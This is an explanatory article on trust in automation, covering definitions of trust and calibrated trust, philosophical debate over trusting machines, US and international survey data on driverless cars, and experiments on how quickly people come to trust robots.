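# Public trust in driverless cars and the "trust but verify" principle for AI decision systems

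## What it means to trust a machine

Trust in automation is a field of research on how people come to depend on machines that make decisions or act for them, and on when that dependence is wise. Engineers and psychologists began studying the subject in the 1970s, as automatic controllers spread through factories and cockpits. It now covers driverless cars, software that advises doctors and officials, and AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools over many steps to finish a task. Most people who depend on these machines cannot inspect how they work. One common response is the maxim "trust but verify", familiar from Cold War arms control, which here means depending on a machine while gathering evidence that it is trustworthy. The maxim is hardest to follow when errors are rare and serious, because a person can use the machine for months without encountering one.

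### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to a system because they expect it to do what they need. A person relies on a system when they let it act or act on its output, whether or not they trust it. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and covers how well it performs the task and how honestly its makers report its limits.

Trusting a machine is different from relying on it, and neither makes the machine trustworthy. A woman who dislikes the idea of driverless cars might take one home at midnight because she can find no other ride. She relies on the car completely but trusts it very little. A man who has only used his car's lane-keeping system at noon might trust it enough to recommend it to his friends, even though it is untrustworthy because it loses the road markings in low sun.

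Researchers find that people's trust in a machine doesn't always match their use of it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a 2026 study of AI advisers, cites earlier evidence that people may accept a system's advice despite having reservations about the system. An operator may also trust a controller but leave it switched off for lack of time to engage it. Surveys of trust and records of use therefore measure different things. Records of use are also ambiguous because, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out, a user who accepts a correct suggestion may have reached the same answer alone.

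### Two definitions from research

The definition of trust above comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the trusting person, whether or not the trusting person can monitor or control that party. Being vulnerable means having something important to lose. A person takes a risk only when they act on this willingness. In the model, people compare their trust with the risk they perceive, and act if the trust is greater. With the same level of trust, someone might let a car park itself but not let it take a child to school.

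Mayer and colleagues also distinguished trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees don't trust him with it. People who lack alternatives may cooperate without trust, much like the midnight passenger. Because ability in one task may not carry over to another, Mayer and colleagues held that asking "Do you trust them?" also requires asking "trust them to do what?"

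The standard definition of trust in machines comes from *Trust in automation* (2004), by the engineers Lee and See. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help an individual achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to reliance unless something such as workload intervenes. Mayer and colleagues define trust as the step after the attitude, the willingness it produces when weighed against the risk.

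Lee and See sorted the information people base their trust on into three categories, which roughly correspond to the ability, integrity and benevolence that Mayer and colleagues found in trust between people.

| Basis of trust | What it concerns | A driverless car, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the machine does, now and in the past | Its crash record on the streets where it operates |
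| Process | How it works, and whether its methods suit the situation | Whether its sensors can detect a cyclist in heavy rain |
| Purpose | Why its designers built it, and whether people use it as they intended | Whether the company built it for city streets or for motorways |

People infer one basis for trust from another. A passenger who has taken ten smooth rides has information only about performance, but she may infer that the software is sound and the company is careful. The rides are weak evidence for both inferences, though passengers often have no other evidence. Lee and See cite evidence that trust with a single basis can be fragile, and that trust based on an understanding of motives survives disappointment better than trust based on reliability alone.

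### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's actual reliability in a given task. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of highly automated driving, describes the ideal as an exact match between a user's trust and the system's objective capabilities.

Suppose a doctor uses two systems to read scans. One is right 99% of the time and the other 80%. Over 1,000 scans each, the first makes 10 errors and the second makes 200. The doctor checks half of each system's output and spots every error in the scans she checks. She catches 105 errors and misses 105, of which 100 come from the weaker system. If she had spent all 1,000 checks on the weaker system, she would have missed only the better system's 10 errors. By checking both equally, she treats them as equally reliable, so she must be trusting at least one of them too much or too little. Lee and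 See call this poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

The value of checking a system depends on how much harm its errors do, as well as how often they occur. A check on the better system finds an error once in 100 attempts, and a check on the weaker system once in five. Checking the better system is equally worthwhile only if each of its errors does twenty times as much harm. That is easily possible with a machine that can kill someone, so a high success rate alone does not justify ending the checks.

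Overtrust is trusting a system more than its reliability warrants, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is trusting it less. Their examples of overtrust include the pilots of an Airbus A320 who did not take manual control even as the autopilot crashed the aircraft, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, nobody intervened, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For undertrust, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. Undertrust usually wastes effort, but it can also lead to deaths. If a driverless car crashes less often than the person who would otherwise drive, refusing the car is more dangerous than using it.

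Trust should also be specific to each function of a machine and to the moment, according to Lee and See, because the machine's capability varies with both. A driver might reasonably trust a car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead but not to handle roadworks, or trust it on a dry afternoon but take over in fog.

### Who drives, and who is exposed

For cars, much of this specificity depends on who is supposed to be watching the road. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, grades driving automation from Level 0, where a person does everything, to Level 5, where the car could drive itself anywhere that a person could. Two of the grades matter most here. Driver assistance, Level 2, steers and brakes while a human driver must keep watching the road. A driverless car, Level 4, does all the driving within its operating domain, and nobody inside has to take over. (A Level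 3 car drives itself in limited conditions, with a person ready to take over when it signals.)

The operating domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which a company has designed the car to drive and the authorities permit it to. One car's domain might be the streets of a single city at moderate speeds, excluding snow. A car's level depends on how much it relies on a person, not on how well it drives. A shuttle that circles a campus at walking pace with nobody in charge inside is a driverless car, while a system that steers smoothly on every motorway in the country is still driver assistance if a person has to supervise it. An owner who treats the motorway system as driverless has misjudged its purpose, however well it has performed.

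The supervising driver is vulnerable to the system's mistakes and also has to catch them. Catching them gets harder as the system improves, because people monitor a machine less closely when it has usually worked, a tendency called automation complacency. A passenger in a robotaxi, or driverless taxi, doesn't have to supervise the car. Her main decision is whether to get in, and after that she depends on the car and the company that runs it.

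A pedestrian at a crossing has not chosen to rely on a driverless car. Ryan (2020) observes in *In AI We Trust* that people who never choose to delegate anything to AI are vulnerable to it too. If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, the pedestrian's exposure does not count as trust, and the passengers' satisfaction is no evidence that the pedestrian consents. Mayer and colleagues borrow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trust, which means considering the alternatives and accepting a risk, and confidence, which is the state of someone who leaves home each morning without thinking of carrying a weapon. Most people who cross the road are confident in this sense.

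Other AI systems that decide or advise put people in similar positions. A patient may never learn that software ranked her scan as low priority. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) notes that many AI systems operate where users have little choice, voice or recourse. For AI agents that write software, *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) distinguishes a developer who relies on an agent and can inspect its code, an organisation that relies on the agents' combined work, and an agent that relies on another agent's output. In the last case, one agent's error can become the next one's input without any person seeing it.

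### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting machines. Their argument starts from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which held that to trust someone is to depend on their good will, and that this is why trust can be betrayed. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had counted on his habits and not on his good will towards them. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," Baier wrote, thinking of shoppers who have to keep buying from the local shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* applies the point to objects, saying that a broken alarm clock may disappoint its owner but cannot betray her.

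Ryan extends the argument to AI. He accepts that AI can meet what he calls the rational account of trust, a prediction that the other party will perform, but replies that this is only reliance. The other accounts require good will or a moral commitment, which he rules out because AI has neither feelings nor responsibility for what it does. He is criticizing a European Commission expert group that proposed trusting the technology itself as well as the people behind it. His practical worry is that calling a machine trustworthy diverts responsibility from those who develop and use it. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about robots, but holds that betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm. This is a stricter test than Baier's, on which a mere lack of good will can be enough to let someone down.

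Good will may be the wrong test even between people. Onora O'Neill, another philosopher, observed that a patient can trust a doctor because she is professional, without expecting good will from her. Katherine Hawley proposed that to trust people is to rely on them to keep a commitment. A car makes no commitments, but the company that operates it and the regulator that licenses it do. A first reply to the objection might therefore be that trust in a machine is really trust in the people responsible for it. Sanford Goldberg takes this view of designed objects generally, and *Beyond Abstract Compliance* describes trust in AI as trust in relationships with developers, deployers and lawmakers. The reply suits the robotaxi passenger, who cannot judge the software but may well believe that the authorities would have kept an unsafe car off the road.

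C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, thinks this leaves something out. A climber deciding whether to trust an old rope cares about what has happened to that rope, and the manufacturer's good intentions do not settle the matter. Some machine-learning systems also work in ways that their own builders do not understand. Nguyen proposes that one kind of trust means no longer questioning whether a thing will do its job, and tending to brush such questions aside when they arise. A person can take this attitude to a rope, a phone or the ground. A novice climber who hangs from a rope and worries about it relies on it but does not yet trust it, much like the passenger gripping the door handle. After another driver hit Nguyen's car head-on, he thought no worse of the average driver's good will and relied on other drivers as much as before, but he could no longer put the danger out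 of his mind.

Nguyen does not claim that a rope deserves moral blame, and he offers his account as an addition to the older ones. He and Ryan can therefore agree that a car cannot wrong anybody, but they differ over whether the word "trust" applies only to things that can. For driverless cars, the choice of word seems less important than the fact that people do stop questioning machines. Nguyen himself warns that doing so too readily is a form of gullibility. Ryan's objection still means that the people who built, deployed or approved a machine have to answer for its failures. They are often also the people who vouched for it beforehand.

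Verification means gathering evidence about a system's performance without relying on claims from the system or its maker. Oversight is the ongoing power of a person or institution to watch, correct and stop a system.

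## What surveys show about public trust in driverless cars

Most Americans have never ridden in a driverless car and would be uneasy in one. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, in which 5% said they had ridden in one. Asked how comfortable they would be doing so, 71% answered "not too" or "not at all" comfortable, 16% "somewhat" and 7% "very" or "extremely". Riders were much more comfortable, with 40% choosing "very" or "extremely", compared with 5% of those who had not ridden in one.

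### How the question changes the answer

The share of Americans who accept driverless cars ranges from 7% to 55%, depending on the survey. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car*, a survey for a university transport centre, asked about comfort. YouGov, which sells polling, asked about safety in *Driverless Cars* (2026) and about trust in a separate survey. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025) gives survey results from the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motorists' organisation that also sells insurance and promotes driver assistance. Cox Automotive sells services to the car trade, so it has a commercial interest in how fast people take up new vehicles. Scripps News reported Cox's 2026 survey without giving the sample.

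| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (Bishop) | 5,119 adults, February 2026 | Comfort riding in a driverless car | 7% very or extremely comfortable; 23% with "somewhat" |
| Batur and Pendyala | 8,567 adults, February–March 2026 | Comfort riding alone in one | 25% somewhat or very comfortable |
| YouGov | 1,112 citizens, May 2026 | Feeling safe as a passenger | 29% somewhat or very safe |
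| YouGov | 1,002 adults | Trust in driverless taxis | 22% a fair amount or a great deal |
| AAA (Puma) | 888 drivers, January 2025 | Trust or fear of riding | 13% would trust it |
| Cox (Scripps News) | Not reported | Openness to using robotaxis | 55% open |

The Pew and university surveys almost agree once both count people who are "somewhat comfortable", even though Pew's figure is 7% and the university's is 25%. AAA's figure is low partly because many of its respondents are unsure. Cox's is high because people can be open to trying a robotaxi and still expect to be nervous in it. The best single estimate for 2026 is probably that about a quarter of Americans would be at least somewhat comfortable.

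Trust also depends on what the car is used for. The market-research firm JD Power and an MIT research consortium supported by carmakers, insurers and suppliers surveyed 2,898 US vehicle owners in April 2026. According to JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), 54% had high trust in a self-driving car to pick up food, but only 31% had high trust in one to transport children. The drop fits Mayer and colleagues' model of trust and risk, although the car poses the same risk to pedestrians on either errand.

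Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) asked 1,280 Los Angeles County residents to rate several kinds of transport. USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* reports that only 9% considered driverless vehicles safe from accidents, but ratings were also low for Uber and Lyft (12%) and private cars (27%). The difference between driverless vehicles and Uber and Lyft was not statistically significant. More residents considered driverless vehicles safe from harassment or crime (23%) than Uber and Lyft (17%). Most of that gap came from women, 21% of whom considered driverless vehicles safe, compared with 13% for Uber and Lyft.

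Discomfort with self-driving cars is common outside the United States, but it varies by country. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, from November 2026, found Britons the most wary, and Auto Express published the full results in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*. In Singapore, 43% would be very or fairly comfortable riding in a self-driving car and 44% would be uncomfortable. In Poland, the shares were 39% and 41%. The comfortable share was 31% in the United States, 30% in Spain, 28% in Italy, 26% in both France and Germany, and 20% in Britain, where 73% were uncomfortable.

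These rankings may not be stable. In a 2021 worldwide poll, Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Globally, nearly two thirds of people would not feel safe* put Italy among the countries most at ease with self-driving cars, with 43% of Italians saying they would feel safe. The foundation, a safety charity, asked a different question of a different sample, so Italians have not necessarily changed their minds. In both polls, no country had more people at ease than not.

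### Why one survey finds 5% have ridden and another 18%

Cox found that 18% of Americans had used a robotaxi, more than three times Pew's figure for driverless cars of any kind. Pew's figure is much more likely to be right, because Batur and Pendyala found 7% and YouGov 4%. Even in Los Angeles County, where the robotaxi company Waymo has offered rides to the public since November 2024, USC found that only 5% had used a driverless service in the past year. Waymo does not yet serve most of the county, according to LAist's *Waymos are everywhere in much of LA*, but most of the United States has no robotaxis at all.

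Sampling could explain part of the difference. Pew recruits its panel from randomly chosen home addresses, so nobody can volunteer for it. Many commercial surveys use opt-in panels, whose members sign up to answer questions for small rewards, and some members click through without reading. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* warns that these respondents tend to answer "yes" whatever the question, and that they distort results most when the behaviour being measured is rare. Good Authority, a political science site, describes an opt-in sample in which 12% of young respondents claimed to have the credentials to operate a nuclear submarine.

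But bogus answers alone would probably not produce 18%. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020) compared six online sources and found that 4% to 7% of respondents in the opt-in ones were bogus. If 5% of Americans have really ridden in a driverless car, and 7% of a survey's respondents are bogus and all claim to have ridden in one, the survey would report about 12%. To reach 18%, about one respondent in seven would have to be bogus. YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, yet its figure is close to Pew's. This may be partly because YouGov asked whether people would want to ride and listed "I already have" among six answers, so a careless "yes" did not count as a ride.

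Wording could account for much of the rest. Only 58% of JD Power's respondents could correctly identify full automation. Some of the others may count a friend's car with driver assistance, or an airport shuttle with an attendant on board, as self-driving. A survey could also have too many respondents from cities with robotaxis. Without Cox's questionnaire and sampling method, nobody can say how much each of these contributed.

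The discrepancy also matters for Cox's other findings. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* reports that 83% of Cox's riders said their view of autonomous vehicles improved after riding in one. If Pew's 5% figure is right and Cox's sample resembled the country, more than two thirds of the people Cox counted as riders had never been in a driverless car.

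### Does riding create trust, or do trusting people ride?

Batur and Pendyala found that 72% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would feel comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of those who hadn't. Riding might make people more comfortable, but the demographics suggest a good deal of self-selection, so some of the difference must have existed before anyone rode. In the same survey, 12.8% of adults aged 25 to 44 had ridden, compared with 1.1% of those 65 and older. The figure was 18.1% among people with graduate degrees and 3.1% among those with some college or an associate degree. Younger and better-educated people are also more comfortable with driverless cars in general.

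Pew's figures allow a rough test of whether self-selection alone could explain why riders are more comfortable than non-riders. In a group of 1,000 Americans matching those figures, 50 have ridden, and 20 of them are very or extremely comfortable. About 48 of the 950 who have not ridden are that comfortable too. If riding changed nobody's mind, all 68 were comfortable from the start, and 29% of them took a ride, compared with 3% of the other 932 people. The comfortable group would have to be about nine times as likely to ride as everyone else, which is a large difference but no larger than the one between age groups.

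This is harder to believe given that only 19% of Americans in YouGov's May survey thought driverless taxis were available in their own city or town. For 29% of the country's enthusiasts to have ridden in one, many would have had to do so while travelling, or enthusiasts would have to be concentrated in the cities with robotaxis. Both are possible to some degree, but it seems more likely that rides changed some minds as well.

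In August 2024, JD Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* found that 76% of riders were confident about riding in a self-driving vehicle, compared with 34% of non-riders who had seen robotaxis in their city and 20% of the general public without experience. Non-riders who had seen robotaxis were therefore 14 points more confident than the general public, and riders were another 42 points more confident. The 42-point gap could come from the ride itself, from more confident people choosing to ride, or from both.

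Support for robotaxis being legal is also higher in Waymo's service areas, at 52% compared with 34% elsewhere, according to a survey of more than 3,000 consumers reported in Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*. Companies may have started in cities where they expected public support, which could explain some of the gap. Living near the cars also doesn't guarantee approval. FOX 4's *Poll* covered a poll for the campaign group Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States in three cities where Waymo operates, and found that 36% of respondents in Austin, 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston considered autonomous vehicles safe.

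Questioning the same people before and after a ride removes the differences between riders and non-riders. *Acceptance and Trust* (2023) did this with 31 drivers of an automated car, whose trust rose sharply on first contact. But people who agree to take part in such studies are rarely typical. In *Evaluating the acceptance of autonomous vehicles in the future* (2023), 78% of participants had positive expectations before the ride, and all of them reported a positive experience afterwards. The quality of the ride also matters. Among 161 people who tried a driverless shuttle in *Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians* (2023), abrupt braking worsened attitudes to the shuttle's comfort.

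A randomised experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would draw 1,000 adults at random from a city with robotaxis, record their attitudes, and offer free rides to a randomly chosen 500. Suppose 200 of them accepted, and 25 of the other 500 rode anyway. Six months later the researchers would compare the two full groups, including those who refused. If 31% of the first group and 24% of the second were comfortable, the offer would have raised the comfortable share by seven points. Since the offer put an extra 35% of the group into a car, the effect on those additional riders would be 7 ÷ 0.35, or 20 points. This assumes that the offer changed attitudes only by getting people to ride, and it does not measure the effect on people who would refuse even a free ride.

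None of these surveys used such a design, so the claim that experience builds trust is plausible but unproven. Robotaxi companies have a reason to favour this claim, because it implies that opposition will fade as fleets grow.

### Knowing more has not meant trusting more

JD Power's respondents have become better informed about driverless cars but not more confident in them. The share who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% in 2024 to 58% in 2026. The firm's index of comfort and willingness to buy was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026. Bryan Reimer of MIT, who worked on the study, concluded that public education would not be enough without open performance data and clear accountability. His conclusion is somewhat more credible because companies that fund this kind of research would benefit from a cheaper solution.

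An earlier survey, Cox Automotive's *Autonomous Vehicles Face Consumer Attitude Problem*, questioned 1,250 people in May 2018 and compared their answers with results from 2016. Awareness of cars that do nearly all the driving rose from 40% to 64%, but the share who found the capability appealing fell from 30% to 17%. The share who would never buy a fully autonomous vehicle rose from 30% to 49%.

Within a single survey, people who know more about driverless cars are often more willing to accept them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a US study in which familiarity and scientific literacy were associated with less concern, though the link was weaker among conservatives. This is compatible with the flat trend. Well-informed people may have been keen on technology before they read about driverless cars, much as riders may have been comfortable with the cars before they rode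 in them. The public also learns bad news, and people who come to understand that nobody will be at the wheel may like the idea less.

AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) covers only licensed drivers with some familiarity with vehicle automation. Over those years, their trust in driver assistance rose, but their comfort with robotaxis declined. Driver assistance leaves them in charge, and they have presumably had more practice with it because it comes with ordinary new cars.

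### Crashes and the AAA series

Since 2016, AAA has asked Americans whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Its results appear in Fortune (2017), Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018), Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*, and F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride |
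|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| January 2025 | 61% |

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the driver of a Tesla Model X died in a crash in California. AAA's next survey found that fear of driverless cars had risen by ten percentage points. Among millennials it rose from 49% to 64%, the largest increase of any generation. The Tesla had only driver assistance, so its crash was poor evidence about driverless cars, but news reports grouped the two deaths together, and the public may well have done the same.

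The timing suggests that the crashes caused the increase, but other results in the series make this less certain. Fear after the crashes was lower than a year earlier. It also rose by 13 points between 2022 and 2023, which AAA's research director said the organisation had not expected. The January 2025 survey had a margin of error of 4.4 points. If the 2024 survey had a similar margin, the fall from 66% to 61% could be due to chance, but the increases in 2018 and 2023 are too large for that. Publicised crashes probably do frighten people for a time, though by 2022 fear had fallen well below its level before the 2018 deaths.

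Opinion that shifts with the news is a poor guide to how reliable a car is, because one crash hardly changes its reliability. In YouGov's May survey, 65% of Americans said a car with an average driver is currently safer to ride in than a driverless car, and 7% said the driverless car is safer. Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer crashes than human drivers do. If its figures are right, many people trust its cars too little, though few of them can check the figures.

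### Jobs, control and the demand for rules

People worry about jobs and liability as well as safety. When YouGov asked about the disadvantages of driverless taxis, 59% of respondents named job losses for drivers, the same share that named technical malfunctions, and 40% named confusion over who is liable after an accident. In Britain, where taxi drivers are already asking for compensation, more than 60% expected a negative effect on jobs.

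A study from the University of California San Diego found even greater concern. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that 85% of 4,631 US adults expected job losses and 46% expected a wider gap between rich and poor. People who were more aware of driverless cars were more willing to ride in them, but also more likely to expect these harms. Although the study appeared in March 2026, it is weak evidence of current opinion because, as Newsmax's *Most Americans Don't Trust Driverless Cars* (2026) notes, the answers date from late 2021, before most Americans could have seen a robotaxi.

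hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* describes a US poll in which 32% would choose a human driver even if robotaxis were cheaper and guaranteed to be safe. Some of these people may not believe the guarantee. Others may want company or help with their luggage, or want the driver to earn a living. Many people also dislike giving up control. Three quarters of Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong.

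Most Americans also want more regulation. In March 2026 Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety (2026) commissioned an online poll of 2,023 adults, in which 81% were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars. About six in ten (61%) expected to feel reassured if the government made companies meet basic safety standards. Most also supported mandatory crash reports (78%), a "vision test" for the cars (76%), and a rule that companies must disclose the conditions in which a car can drive safely and keep it within them (74%).

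The sponsor lobbies Congress for these measures and published the poll while Congress was debating a transport bill. It also gave a second set of figures that excludes people without an opinion, which raises reported support for the vision test from 76% to 92%. The 61% reflects people's predictions of how they would feel under rules that the question did not spell out. They might feel differently after the next crash, and people who feel reassured may still be unwilling to ride.

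YouGov, a pollster not campaigning on the issue, found similar demand in its May survey, in which 71% wanted driverless cars to be more regulated and 6% wanted them to be less regulated. Riding in the cars does not seem to reduce this demand. In Batur and Pendyala's study, riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable, but just as likely to want manual control and a say for communities in how AI is used.

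## Why trust in a machine can form quickly

People who are nervous about driverless cars can relax within a ride or two. JD Power's *Most Consumers Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community* (2023), an early study now mainly of historical interest, surveyed 408 residents of Phoenix and San Francisco in July 2023 who had ridden in a robotaxi or seen one. Among the riders, 47% gained trust during a ride, 51% kept the high trust they already had, and 2% lost trust. These shares add up to 100%, so no rider started wary and stayed just as wary. That would be surprising in a random group of people, but JD Power described the riders as adopters of new technology, and they were recalling a ride they had chosen to take.

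Riders trusted robotaxis even though nearly 60% of them did not think the cars drove better than a human. Non-riders answered similarly.

### Disposition, situation and learning

Hoff and Bashir (2015) divided trust in automation into three layers, a scheme that Zhang et al. apply to automated vehicles. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the weather or how much is at stake. Learned trust comes from what a person knows about the system through use or reputation. One ride is unlikely to change anyone's disposition, so rapid changes in trust must come mostly from the situation and learning.

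People's disposition still affects how much they trust a machine at first. For *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 16 blind and low-vision people in Australia, several of whom described their trust as "blind faith". They already trust their lives to drivers they cannot see, and one remarked that such a car might as well be driverless. The researchers had played them a promotional video for Waymo beforehand, and then drove them around in a van with a human driver. The study is therefore better evidence of what blind passengers expect than of how they would react to a real driverless car.

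Interviews with robotaxi riders show that trust depends on the situation. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 riders in China in late 2025 and took 22 rides themselves. One rider trusted the car more in sunshine because rain would affect its cameras and sensors. Another avoided it in heavy traffic or when there were many pedestrians. Both adjusted their trust to the conditions, as calibrated trust requires, although neither had figures for how much less well the car performed in worse conditions.

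### What passengers notice during a ride

Passengers tend to interpret smooth, predictable motion as competence. Ma and colleagues found that this kind of motion reassured their participants, as did the clicking of the indicator before a turn. One rider told Deng and He that he or she felt reassured because the car kept to a suitable speed, never overtook and always gave way to pedestrians.

A smooth ride is a reasonable sign of a careful human driver, because someone who brakes gently has usually seen the hazard early. But engineers can make a driverless car brake more gently without improving its ability to detect a cyclist. A careful car can also give a rough ride. One rider in Wuhan said the robotaxi kept braking hard because it followed the traffic rules while other drivers cut in front of it.

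Many robotaxis also have a screen that shows passengers some of what the car has detected. One rider liked zooming in on the map and finding the roadworks marked on it. The display is evidence that the car has information about the roadworks, but it cannot show an object that the car has failed to detect. A passenger would have to look out of the window to notice that the screen was missing something.

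Displays can also raise trust without giving any evidence of how well the car drives. Deng and He describe a virtual-reality study in which Brandt and colleagues compared robotaxi displays that used text, text with audio, or text with audio and a human avatar. Trust rose as the displays became richer. By contrast, a rider who saw "sensor lost" on the dashboard had no idea what it meant, and said that a more nervous person might have been quite scared. A company that wants passengers to feel at ease therefore has some incentive to add avatars and hide such warnings.

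Fear also fades when nothing bad happens. A man who had taken more than 100 robotaxi rides told Deng and He that he used to worry about the car running out of power or losing its signal. He stopped worrying because neither had happened. Similarly, as users gain experience with AI agents, they tend to give the agents more freedom.

Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, measured how quickly people come to trust a robot. They asked 110 people to imagine going on a four-week safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day the participants chose between an entertaining jungle trip and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the cat. Their average trust in the robot, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 5.0 to 7.2 in an uneventful first week, but only to 7.8 over the next two. The risk was imaginary and most participants were students or people with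 an academic background, so the exact numbers may not apply to cars.

### Trust borrowed from other people and institutions

People can also come to trust a machine before they use it, by watching others. Cai and Wang (2026), in *From Trial to Deployment*, analysed 336 survey responses from Wuhan, where Baidu runs a large robotaxi service called Apollo Go. About 60% of respondents had ridden in one of its cars. More than 76% agreed that seeing widespread use of autonomous taxis increased their trust, and 59% said that use by friends and family influenced their choice. In JD Power's 2023 survey, 81% of non-riders wanted to hear about other people's experiences before trying a robotaxi.

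People in groups can be more willing to comply with a machine, even when they have doubts about it. In *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017), a robot outside a secure student dormitory asked passers-by to let it in. Ten of 14 groups did so, compared with 3 of 16 people on their own. Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues (2022), summarising the study in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, report that many of those who let the robot in said afterwards that they had recognised it as a security risk. Some groups may have been amused or unwilling to make a fuss, so their behaviour does not show that they trusted the robot.

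Trust can also come from an institution. In 1996 Meyerson, Weick and Kramer introduced the term "swift trust" for the trust that forms in temporary teams such as film crews. The members have no time to get to know one another, so they rely on each person's role and on whoever selected the team. A robotaxi passenger can rely on a brand or a permit in the same way. One rider told Deng and He that the cars must have reached a certain level of capability if the authorities allowed them to operate. Another was reassured that companies had introduced the cars city by city, at first with safety operators on board.

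People can trust a machine because of the institutions behind it, even without much confidence in those institutions. About two thirds of Cai and Wang's respondents considered autonomous taxis safe, yet about 77% thought that current legislation and oversight were insufficient.

Personal experience can also quickly outweigh what people have learned about a machine from others. Ullrich and colleagues showed some participants good reviews of the feeding robot and others bad ones. Average trust started at 5.3 in the first group and 4.7 in the second, but after a week of successful feeding the groups did not differ significantly. Videos had a larger initial effect. Average trust was 6.5 among participants who saw the robot work and 3.5 among those who saw it fail, but after a week it had risen to 7.6 and 6.8. People may therefore discount other users' experience once they have some of their own,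 even though a rare fault is more likely to appear among many users than to one person in a week.

### The robot that had just failed

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the best-known demonstration of rapid trust, an experiment in which people followed a robot that many of them had just watched make mistakes. Researchers asked volunteers, most of them college students, to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read an article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot and, for some volunteers, made it enter the wrong room and circle twice before going to the right one. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing them towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, away from the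 marked exit they had come in through.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. The researchers also ran smaller exploratory trials with more serious failures. Across all the trials, 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit, according to R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016). So 11 of the 16 people in the exploratory trials must have followed it. In some of these trials the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave the way they had come.

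The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. Washburn and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that many volunteers had not noticed they had a choice. Only a third had noticed the other doorway. In Washburn and colleagues' own experiment, people followed a delivery robot around a library and stopped beside an emergency exit. They noticed the exit in 6 of 14 trials when the robot only made sounds, and in none of 6 when it spoke. The volunteers in the smoke may also have been watching the robot instead of looking for a way out. They also knew they were in a study, and some may have doubted that the fire was real.

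Later experiments only partly support the result. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes a virtual evacuation that varied whether the robot had made a mistake and whether a crowd was running the other way. These are the shares who followed a robot that led them towards an exit:

| | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
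| No earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Earlier mistake | 60% | Under 12% |

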